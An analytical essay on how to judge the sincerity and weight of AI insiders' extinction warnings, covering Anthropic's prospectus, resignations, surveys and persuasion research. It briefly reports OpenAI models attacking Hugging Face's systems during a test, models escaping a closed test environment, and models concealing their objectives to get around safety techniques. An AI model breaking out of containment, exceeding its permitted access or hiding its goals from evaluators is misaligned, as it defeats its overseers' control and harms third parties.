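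The tension is sharpest in the company's main plan, which is to use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz calls this "closing the loop", and he says Anthropic claims that it will lose to competitors if it doesn't achieve it. Hubinger fears the superintelligence that might arise from this process. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company wanted investors' money for a race towards AI that acts more independently, although it admitted that its safety work might not keep up.

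Anthropic has made at least one expensive choice on principle. It refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it warned investors that customers might delay purchases or avoid its products.

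Only Anthropic bore these costs, and other AI companies could still take the government's business. Some researchers and customers may admire the company for the refusal, but that gain is uncertain. The refusal shows that its leaders are willing to lose money for a principle, as Anna was when she gave up her shares. It is much weaker evidence that Amodei believes his forecast, because someone who put the chance of extinction at zero could object to mass surveillance just as strongly.

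OpenAI has also slowed its own development, which put it at a disadvantage because other companies did not have to stop at the same time. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and the Associated Press reported in September that it had paused training of its latest models. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) mentions that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September after poor results in safety tests.

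But the pauses followed serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's models had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Seymour denies that this was a rebellion, because the testers had given the models the tools to act and had loosened the safety restrictions. Even if he is right, a company whose software has broken into someone else's systems has ordinary legal reasons to stop and repair it. The pauses show that OpenAI believed its current models were hard to keep within limits. That belief matters because it rests on direct knowledge, but it isn't a forecast of extinction.

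On 12 September OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" and said the company could deal with safety questions more easily while it was private. If companies issued warnings mainly to raise share prices, they should want to list when the warnings were most prominent. OpenAI put off its sale, while Anthropic went ahead in November. Burry replies that the delay hides slowing growth. That may be true, but his account then fits either decision, because he can explain a listing as profiting from the hype and a postponement as hiding its end. The delay probably cost Altman less than it cost his staff, who were waiting to sell shares, since he reportedly owned no equity in OpenAI.

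### What Anthropic told investors

Much of what company heads say in essays and interviews carries little legal risk. A *prospectus*, the document in which a company describes itself to people who might buy its shares, carries more because investors can sue if it misleads them. The State of AI therefore treats the prospectus as a more serious test than Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, which it says required unusually little sacrifice and was good for the brand.

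Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if misused, weaponised or given a high degree of autonomy. Nolan adds that Anthropic acknowledged this concern "within our organization". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, or 28%. SpaceX, which listed earlier in the year, used 38 pages out of more than 250, or about 15% at most. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks.

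Companies include such warnings because the law gives them a reason to disclose dangers to investors. If Anthropic had left out the danger and one of its models had then caused a disaster, investors who lost money could have sued, pointing out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning the public about such a disaster while the company sold them shares. Because Anthropic described the danger, their case would be much weaker. If no disaster happens, nobody will have lost money by reading the warning. A company in this position has good reason to include the warning whether or not its managers are worried, and Anthropic had even less choice because Amodei had already given it in public.

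As an invented example, suppose that 99% of companies whose managers believed in the danger would disclose it, and so would 90% of companies whose managers didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the disclosure is only very weak evidence that the managers believe in the danger. The threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from hiding risks and from boasting about their products, but it does little to discourage them from describing a risk they privately consider remote.

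Some of the more specific admissions are better evidence. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It also said that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that this might make it harder to measure whether they were safe. Anthropic knows these things directly, as Harris knew about the cocaine, and they could reasonably put off a customer. But the admissions also contain good news for investors, because a model that can do research is worth a lot of money.

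Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also thinks the company understates its willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus's sentence about existential risks is conditional and gives no probability, whereas Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 25%.

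If Mowshowitz is right, this is evidence against the strongest version of the marketing argument. A company that thought talk of extinction would raise its share price had good reason to emphasise it in the document investors were about to read. The founders' letter instead says, fairly mildly, that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good". This suggests that Anthropic expected investors to dislike talk of extinction, and that Amodei's blunter public statements were therefore at least somewhat against its interest. But lawyers write cautiously for every client, and the tone may be mostly theirs. Other readers noticed the danger more than the restraint. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* calls the prospectus one of the wildest of the decade, and notes that Anthropic also presents itself there as best placed to deal with the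 risk.

### Why the share price doesn't settle it

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. It sold about 956 million new shares, raising roughly $79 billion before fees, and existing holders sold another 24 million. A warning that moved the price by 1% would have changed the company's proceeds by about $800 million.

We can't tell from the price whether the warnings cost the company money or earned it money. We would need to know what investors would have paid for an otherwise identical company whose leaders had never mentioned extinction. The warnings cost the company more than $11 billion if that figure was $95 a share, but earned it more than $7 billion if it was $75. Comparing the price with the proposed range doesn't help either, because Anthropic proposed the range after the September warnings and the October prospectus, so the range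 already reflected whatever effect they had. The higher price shows that demand was stronger than the company and its banks expected, but they might have underestimated it for many reasons, such as revenue.

Economists sometimes try to isolate the effect of news with an *event study*. They compare the change in a share's price just after the news with the change they would expect given how the rest of the market moved. For example, suppose the market rises by 1% on the day of a company's warning, and the company's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market. The shares should then rise by 1.5%. If they fall by 2.5% instead, the economists would attribute a fall of 4 percentage points to the warning.

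This method needs a share that trades on an exchange, news that surprises investors, and no other important news at the same time. Anthropic's shares did not trade on an exchange when Coxon resigned in September. Mowshowitz used prediction markets to estimate that the company's value fell by about 4% in response to its summer revenue figures. He added that the fall was this small only because traders already knew that Anthropic had been through a difficult period. Warnings about AI have the same problem, since anyone following Amodei had heard them for years.

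Even a good event study would measure how investors reacted, while the evidence for a speaker's sincerity depends on how he expected them to react. If Amodei thought his essay would reduce Anthropic's value and published it anyway, he was willing to accept that loss, even if investors ended up reacting well. Kokotajlo's refusal is evidence of sincerity for the same reason, although he probably kept his units. A study of past warnings would help mainly by showing what an informed company head should have expected.

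Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November, so researchers can study how its later warnings affect the share price. They will need many warnings, because the price fell by 13% between the opening and the close on the first day, and a 1% effect from a single speech would be impossible to detect among movements of that size.

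## Allowing for who speaks and who stays silent

Most people who work at AI companies have never said in public how dangerous they think AI is. Even a listener who correctly judges the sincerity of everyone who has spoken can therefore misjudge what insiders in general believe. This matters especially for Coxon's warning, because he described what "the people building AI" believe as well as what he believes himself.

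### Twenty-five resignations

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees. Fifty of them put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 60%, and the other 4,950 put it at 2%. Twenty-five of the fifty resign over the risk and give up their shares. The public hears 25 sincere warnings with an average forecast of 60%, while the average across the whole staff was 2.6%. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that occurs when the people who speak are not typical of those who could have spoken.

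At another company of the same size, 2,000 employees put the chance at 60% and 3,000 put it at 2%, so the average is about 25%. The 2,000 have families and unvested shares, and only one in eighty of them resigns, so the public again hears 25 warnings. A listener can't tell from the warnings which company they came from.

If the 25 had given up more money, he would be surer that they meant it, but he would still know nothing about the 4,975 who stayed. To infer opinions from resignations, he needs to know what proportion of believers resign, and nobody has measured that.

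The number of warnings also depends on the number of employees. If the first company grew to 20,000 people with the same mix of opinions, it would produce 100 warnings, and newspaper readers might conclude that alarm was spreading among its staff. AI companies have hired quickly, which probably explains some of the recent increase in warnings.

### Silence that companies pay for

The second company's believers stay silent partly because they would lose money by leaving. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) looked for a similar effect in companies accused of misreporting their finances. They studied 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), they compared these companies with every other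 company in a large executive pay database that faced no such allegation.

False accounts usually keep a share price up, so an employee with options loses money when someone exposes the accounts. While the alleged misreporting lasted, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their total shares, against 1.62% at the other companies. Fortune (2017) puts the difference at only 14%, probably because the researchers also adjusted for other differences between the companies. It adds that the rate of grants fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped. Among the accused companies, those with no employee whistleblower had granted options on 2.44% of their shares, and those with one had granted 1.37%.

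The study can't show that the options caused the silence. In a published reply, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. For example, fast-growing companies tend to pay in options, and their staff may trust managers more and suspect less. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out an argument for the opposite effect, that people who own shares for the long term should want to stop a fraud before it grows.

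Equity probably silences AI researchers through the risk of dismissal. It is unclear whether a warning about extinction lowers a company's share price, so a researcher can't assume that speaking will reduce the value of his shares. But he loses his unvested shares if the company dismisses him, and even if he thinks that is unlikely, he may decide that a post on X isn't worth the risk.

Contracts have also kept people silent. In June 2024, weeks after the press exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not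 to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much because those laws mainly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved legal conduct.

Seven of the thirteen, including Kokotajlo, signed by name. The six anonymous signers included all four current OpenAI employees. Those four may have overestimated the danger to their jobs, but they evidently thought there was some. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at one of the two companies, so he risked more than the named signers who had already left. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

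Employees may also worry about what their colleagues will think. Zershaaneh Qureshi, in notes on a podcast interview, describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, though she thinks it harms technical safety researchers less. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate their alarm. He knows firsthand what people told him, but frightened people tend to confide in colleagues who share their fears, so his private conversations were also a selected sample.

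Sceptics can also stay silent. An engineer who thinks the whole subject is silly may keep that to himself if his company's chief executive warns of catastrophe.

### People who spoke and kept their jobs

Hubinger and Marks are useful examples because they didn't have to resign to speak. Hubinger replied to Coxon under his own name, writing "Jacob is correct here" and giving his estimate of more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Marks wrote that he was posting in a personal capacity.

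Neither man risked much by giving a frightening forecast. Amodei's estimate is reportedly between 10% and 25%, so Anthropic could hardly have dismissed Hubinger for agreeing with its chief executive. Hubinger also leads research on alignment, a field that attracts more money when people are afraid. He took a greater risk by writing that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and isn't clearly on track to have one. He knows the subject directly, and customers and investors might dislike such an admission about his own department. He softened it by saying that Anthropic was trying its best. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, the company responded to the warnings by stressing that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

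Marks described how opinion is distributed among employees, which is what a listener most needs to know: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If this is true, it may be because senior people see more unreleased work, and then their concern deserves extra weight. But senior people also tend to have joined earlier, when a small company founded over safety would have attracted mostly worried people. Marks works on safety himself and may know the opinions of safety staff better than those of the sales team.

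Other insiders supported Coxon within days. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports a wave of support from employees at various AI companies, including several of Coxon's former colleagues. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June and thought Coxon was right about what many researchers believe. It also quotes Jason Wolfe, who still worked at OpenAI and was worried that AI could go badly in several ways. Wolfe's statement is vaguer than Hubinger's, but it is more informative in one respect, because OpenAI is less known for hiring worried people.

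The largest group of insiders to speak did so before Coxon resigned. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan later put the number at more than 1,300. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time" and that it "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Information Age, *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*).

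Signing carried almost no risk. A company can't easily punish a thousand people for signing alongside its own co-founders, and a junior employee might even sign to please the co-founders. The request is also mild, since someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably want a way to slow down. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about the pace of AI extends far beyond the few people who resigned, but we can't tell from it how many signers share Hubinger's estimate.

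The number who didn't sign is also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic together have roughly 9,300 employees, so at most about one in seven signed. The proportion must be lower than that, because some signers worked at Google, Meta and elsewhere. Many of those who didn't sign may have agreed but been too busy, or may never have seen the letter.

The BBC found insiders who disagreed with Coxon. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, says that several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind doubted that AI would cause mass death. Some replied only "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it lacked details and evidence.

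That former employee risked nothing, because the BBC didn't name him or her. Anonymity lets people be frank, but it prevents readers from checking whether the speaker still owns shares or has quarrelled with Coxon. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, gave his name when he said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that kill people. But Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, so Fraser was unlikely to get into trouble for saying this.

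Rishub Jain spent seven years at DeepMind and founded an AI safety research company in the summer of 2026. He had a reason to sound alarmed, because such a company benefits if people are worried. Yet he told the BBC that AI staff hadn't woken up the previous week thinking AI would kill everyone, because people had discussed the idea for years. He was disputing that the idea was new, and he may still think the risk is considerable. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, is a clearer case of a sceptic who left. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". So not everyone who leaves a safety job expects a catastrophe.

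### Asking researchers outside the companies

A survey can reach people who would never resign or post about AI, and AI Impacts has run one since 2016. For its latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal the year before. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten, most were academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

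The general question was how likely AI progress was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reproduces the wording in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

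These answers are hard to explain as marketing, since a university researcher has no AI company to promote. They show that estimates around 10% are common outside the companies. Scott Alexander writes that outside experts are "just as concerned" as insiders, but the survey can't establish that because it has no comparable sample of company staff. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in it, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts got its addresses.

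Like the 2022 figure, the median has no deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's estimate. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, so McCoy's "p(zoo)" might count. Respondents also disagree widely. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk.

The low response rate could also hide a selection effect. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 51% among respondents would correspond to about 34% of everyone AI Impacts wrote to, which would still be a remarkable proportion. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that most groups it could compare replied at similar rates, but it couldn't compare worried people with unworried ones because it didn't know the views of people who never replied.

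Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 round framed the question. AI Impacts acknowledges that framing matters, and explains in its *FAQ* that it asks about several topics in different ways and reports the differences. These can be large. Respondents in the latest round gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

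Survey answers are also cheap talk, and some may be hasty. In the same survey, 34% of respondents were most optimistic about a faster global pace of AI development and 29% about the current pace. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more and still didn't want to slow down. They may think that speed is safer, or they may never have taken their own number very seriously. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely.

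The answers predate the incidents of 2026. Cybernews ran a newer online poll in October 2026, but it covered only 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible.

### Ten warnings from one circle

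Listeners who hear similar warnings from ten insiders may overcount the evidence if the insiders didn't reach their beliefs separately. The invented listener from earlier began with a 10% chance of disaster and thought an insider's sincere belief was about 1.5 times as likely if the disaster was coming as if it wasn't. If ten insiders reached that belief separately, she should multiply the ten ratios together, but if they all took it from the same person, she should count the ratio once.

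| How the ten warnings arose | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement, repeated by nine others | 1.5 | 14% |
| Three separate judgements | 3.4 | 27% |
| Ten separate judgements | 58 | 86% |

The listener's answer depends almost entirely on how the speakers came to agree. In AI, many of them know one another. Paul Christiano, who warned in September of an irreversible loss of control, worked with Amodei on OpenAI's safety team in 2017. Thomas Larsen, who explained to Scripps News how AI might cause a plague, works at Kokotajlo's forecasting non-profit and used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president expects everyone to die if someone builds superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading researchers as routinely debating and calculating the odds of extinction. People who do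 this for years tend to converge on similar numbers.

The way journalists and campaigners collect warnings adds to the problem. After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at about half, and that Nanda put it at 10% or more, a figure he found absurdly high. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more willing to take part, and that safety staff were overrepresented. Kokotajlo and Nanda had also signed the *Right to Warn* letter. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), an article about the reaction to Coxon's thread,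 gathered warnings from nine experts.

Similar percentages can also refer to different events. Irving gave no date for his estimate, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hinton's "not unreasonable" was a comment on Hubinger's 10% figure, so the two are not independent estimates.

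Kauk's study contains an extreme case of agreement without independence. He put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10.0%. Their answers varied only about a fifth as much as those of the human researchers, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, including the published polls. They should therefore not be counted as the opinions of 241 more experts.

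People who share a source can all be right. If ten engineers condemn a bridge after reading the same inspection report, all ten are right if the report is sound. But an eleventh engineer adds little evidence by reading that report, and much more by inspecting the bridge himself. Similarly, a warning from someone who has run new tests on an unreleased model, or who doubted the danger until recently, is stronger evidence than another warning from someone who has held the same view since 2013. The same applies to sceptics, since several of the BBC's doubters may have learned their doubts from one another.

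### What legal protection does to the signal

Laws that protect whistleblowers make it less risky to speak out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and protects their reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

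In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, the bill would protect employees who report AI dangers to public safety even if the company has broken no law, and would stop companies from making staff sign those rights away. Federal law already protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report securities fraud, but not when they only report a frightening forecast.

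Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 1,000 employees and 200 of them believe that its models are dangerously out of control. Without legal protection, 10 of the 200 believers speak out, along with 1 of the 800 others, who has a grudge. A listener can be 91% sure that any one speaker is sincere. After a law makes speaking safer, 80 believers and 32 others speak out, and the others may be angry, ambitious or careless. The listener can now be only 71% sure, because the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a believer is to speak out than a non-believer, has fallen from 40 to 10.

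The public is still better off, because it hears from 80 believers instead of 10 and gets a much better idea of how many there are. More of the speakers will also have facts that an official can check, such as the results of a failed safety test, and checking facts works better than guessing at motives. Silence also becomes more informative. When speaking is dangerous, employees may be quiet because they are contented or because they are frightened. If speaking were completely safe and only three of the 1,000 employees reported a danger, a listener could reasonably conclude that most of the others hadn't seen one.

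California's law would probably not have protected Coxon's warning, because he posted it on X and it was mostly a forecast. Researchers who publicly forecast what will happen by 2030 still depend on their employers' tolerance, so public forecasts from people who could lose their jobs will remain somewhat stronger evidence of sincerity than reports to an official.

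## Allowing for how a sacrifice sways its audience

Very little in Coxon's warning was new. Prospect notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same danger in a 2014 book, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's president and founder argued it at length in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But a junior researcher's resignation started the public debate. The presenter of *Newsnight* replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton then defended Hubinger's estimate on the programme.

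Coxon could offer what the books couldn't, because he had worked inside the companies and had given something up to leave. Either fact might explain the reaction, but so might the timing. Prospect suggests that his posts may have been the last straw for a public that was already uneasy. A single case can't separate these explanations, but psychologists can do so in experiments that change one fact about a speaker and keep his words the same.

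### Speakers who take the unexpected side

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument that supposedly came from a convicted criminal. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but when he argued for stronger ones he was about as persuasive as a respected official making the same case. Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion* cites the experiment to illustrate a general tendency to trust people who have nothing to gain. A criminal stands to lose from stronger courts, so readers looked for another reason he would ask for them, and the obvious one was that he was right.

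Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined this reasoning more closely in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their design. Participants read about a town whose main industry was polluting a river, then read part of a speech by a lawyer running for mayor who wanted strict controls. Some learned that he had worked with industry, others with environmentalists. The researchers also varied whether he was speaking to the company's workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

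These details gave readers two reasons to distrust him. A lawyer who has spent years among environmentalists may have a one-sided picture of the facts, which Wood calls a *knowledge bias*. A lawyer speaking to environmentalists may be telling them what they want to hear, which she calls a *reporting bias*. Readers thought the lawyer was sincere when he had a one-sided background and insincere when he agreed with his audience, but in both cases he was less persuasive than when he said something unexpected. People can therefore judge sincerity separately from accuracy if they know enough about the speaker.

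Giving up shares counters the suspicion of reporting bias, because few people give up money to say something they don't believe, but it doesn't counter the suspicion of knowledge bias. Most newspaper readers knew only that Coxon had worked for AI companies, and they expect such people to be enthusiastic about AI. To them, his warning resembled the criminal's request for tougher courts. But Coxon had been drawn to Anthropic by its reputation for worrying about safety. A reader who knows this will find his warning less surprising, closer to an environmental lawyer's speech in favour of clean rivers, although his words and his loss are the same.

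Other studies give stronger support to this account of how audiences reason than to the claim that speakers who take unexpected positions change more minds. Wood lists nine studies, including Walster's, in which such speakers generally seemed more honest or impartial and were more persuasive, but she also mentions two in which the predicted effects did not fully appear. In her own experiment, 288 female students read interviews with a fictional student who had strong views for or against free speech and then gave an opinion on restricting pornography on campus. When his opinion didn't fit his earlier views, readers thought him less biased and more influenced by factual evidence. Wood's thesis is inconsistent about whether he also persuaded them more. In the results section, she reports that opinions moved further when he took the expected side, but in the discussion she reports the opposite.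 The overall effect was only marginally significant, so the experiment is not a clear replication.

The students also remembered fewer of Jim H.'s arguments when he took the unexpected side than when they knew nothing about his background. Among those who read the unexpected version, students who thought him less biased tended to remember fewer arguments. Wood suggests that they didn't care much about the topic and used his apparent fairness as a shortcut. An earlier study by Eagly and Chaiken found the reverse for topics that affected students directly, such as the job market they would face. If Wood is right, someone who half-listens to a radio item about Coxon will probably remember that he gave up his shares and forget why he expects a disaster.

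### Beliefs that people act on

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people adopt beliefs partly because of costly signals, which he called *credibility-enhancing displays*. In his best-known example, one person tells another that a certain mushroom is safe to eat. The listener has much more reason to believe this if the speaker eats one.

*Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* describes this habit as a way of avoiding deception. It protects a learner from liars, but much less from honest people who are wrong. This weakness is easy to miss in the mushroom example, because a man who has stayed healthy after eating the mushrooms for years has shown both that he thinks they are safe and that they are. A researcher who gives up shares hasn't tested the forecast in this way. Henrich wanted to explain how costly practices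 become common, and *Explaining costly religious practices* gives worship and observing taboos as further examples. Religions that contradict one another all have followers who fast and make other sacrifices, and they can't all be right.

The largest test of Henrich's idea is *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018), which studied a solar panel campaign in 56 Connecticut towns with 1.4 million residents altogether. In each town, a volunteer encouraged neighbours to install panels through a group scheme. About a third of the volunteers installed panels through the scheme themselves, and they recruited 38% more residents than the others.

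Enthusiastic volunteers might both install panels and campaign harder, which would produce the same pattern. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore used the fact that only some volunteers' houses were suitable for panels, since a roof's slope and shade presumably have nothing to do with how hard its owner campaigns. Using only the differences in installation that came from the roofs, they estimated that a volunteer who installed panels brought in about 27 extra installations per town. Without this correction, the estimate was 19, with a wide margin of error.

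They then ran three online experiments with about 1,800 people. In one, 200 participants read an appeal from a volunteer and rated how likely they were to install panels on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.06 if the volunteer had installed them himself and 3.97 if he hadn't. The difference was 0.75 *standard deviations* (a measure of how much answers typically vary from person to person), which psychologists usually call fairly large. When the researchers repeated the test with four other unusual behaviours, such as buying only second-hand goods, the average effect was 0.33 standard deviations.

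Another experiment, with 399 people, is the most useful for judging warnings about AI. Participants also imagined accidentally overhearing the volunteer say in confidence what he really thought of solar power. His private opinion changed their answers by 1.86 standard deviations, while whether he had installed panels changed them by only 0.25. Participants were far keener when he hadn't installed panels but privately believed in them (4.89) than when he had installed them but privately didn't believe in them (2.46).

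The audience therefore sensibly used the act mainly to find out what the volunteer believed, but then gave his belief a great deal of weight. This may be reasonable for solar panels, since a campaigner has probably looked into the costs and savings, and his roof is much like his neighbours'. Listeners who give an AI researcher's belief as much weight would be assuming that he understands the future about as well as the volunteer understands panels.

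Evidence about solar panels may not apply to forecasts of human extinction, and polls on AI policy can't show whether it does. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an opinion piece for a campaign group, cites a figure of 89% public support for regulating AI, but someone can want regulation without believing Coxon. A more direct test would give several groups the same forecast, word for word, but attribute it to a different speaker for each group: a current employee, a former employee who gave up shares, a chief executive or a university professor. Each group would say whether the speaker believes the forecast and how likely it is to come true. If the former employee scored much higher than the professor on both, the audience would be treating his sincerity as evidence of accuracy, since the forecasts would be identical.

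### Announcing that there is nothing left to gain

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) studied advisers who admitted that they *did* have something to gain. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. An adviser who had seen the jar close up suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers with a reason to exaggerate did so more when participants were going to be told of that reason, and participants didn't correct enough for the exaggeration.

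Suppose a jar holds £20. An adviser whose interest is secret suggests £24, and the listener takes off £1 out of general caution, so she is wrong by £3. An adviser who has disclosed his interest suggests £28, and the listener takes off £3, so she is wrong by £5. Cain and his colleagues thought that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given fair warning.

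Later experiments found that the effect depends on the situation. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could make people trust advice less but follow it more, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that mandatory disclosure helped when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, because many avoided one so that they could say they had none.

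A speaker who says he has nothing left to gain is making that last kind of disclosure. When Coxon said it to Axios, it was true only of Anthropic, because he still held OpenAI shares. A listener who takes such a statement to cover every interest will be too trusting, as Cain's participants were, because she adjusts for what the speaker has told her but not for how he might use the disclosure. She should ask what the statement leaves out, such as shares in another company, the next job, or the approval of friends who share his fear. A researcher who has already made a sacrifice may also feel entitled to put things strongly, as some of Cain's advisers seemed to, though that is a guess from a very different setting.

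It also helps to separate a sacrifice from the telling of it. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* makes this distinction for generous acts. A person may give money away for private reasons, and only later realise that the gift makes him look trustworthy and start mentioning it. The paper argues that showing people evidence of an act may be a less reliable signal than the act itself, because a person chooses what to show. Coxon's decision to leave two months before his shares were due is evidence of his sincerity. Talking to reporters made the sacrifice public but didn't add to it. He also chose what to show, and left out the value of his OpenAI shares.

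An embarrassing admission can benefit the speaker. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public finds researchers more trustworthy and credible when they criticise their own work and promise to reform it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence may therefore have made him, and perhaps the company, seem more honest to some people. But he could hardly have counted on that. Newport reacted to the same admission in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* by welcoming a call to boycott Anthropic's products and suggesting that Congress should act next.

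### Reading the argument without its speaker

These findings predict that readers will treat a sincere forecast as an accurate one, especially if they don't look closely at the reasons. A reader can guard against this by writing down the forecast without the speaker's name, job or resignation, and noting how likely she thinks it is. She then adds those details back and notes her estimate again.

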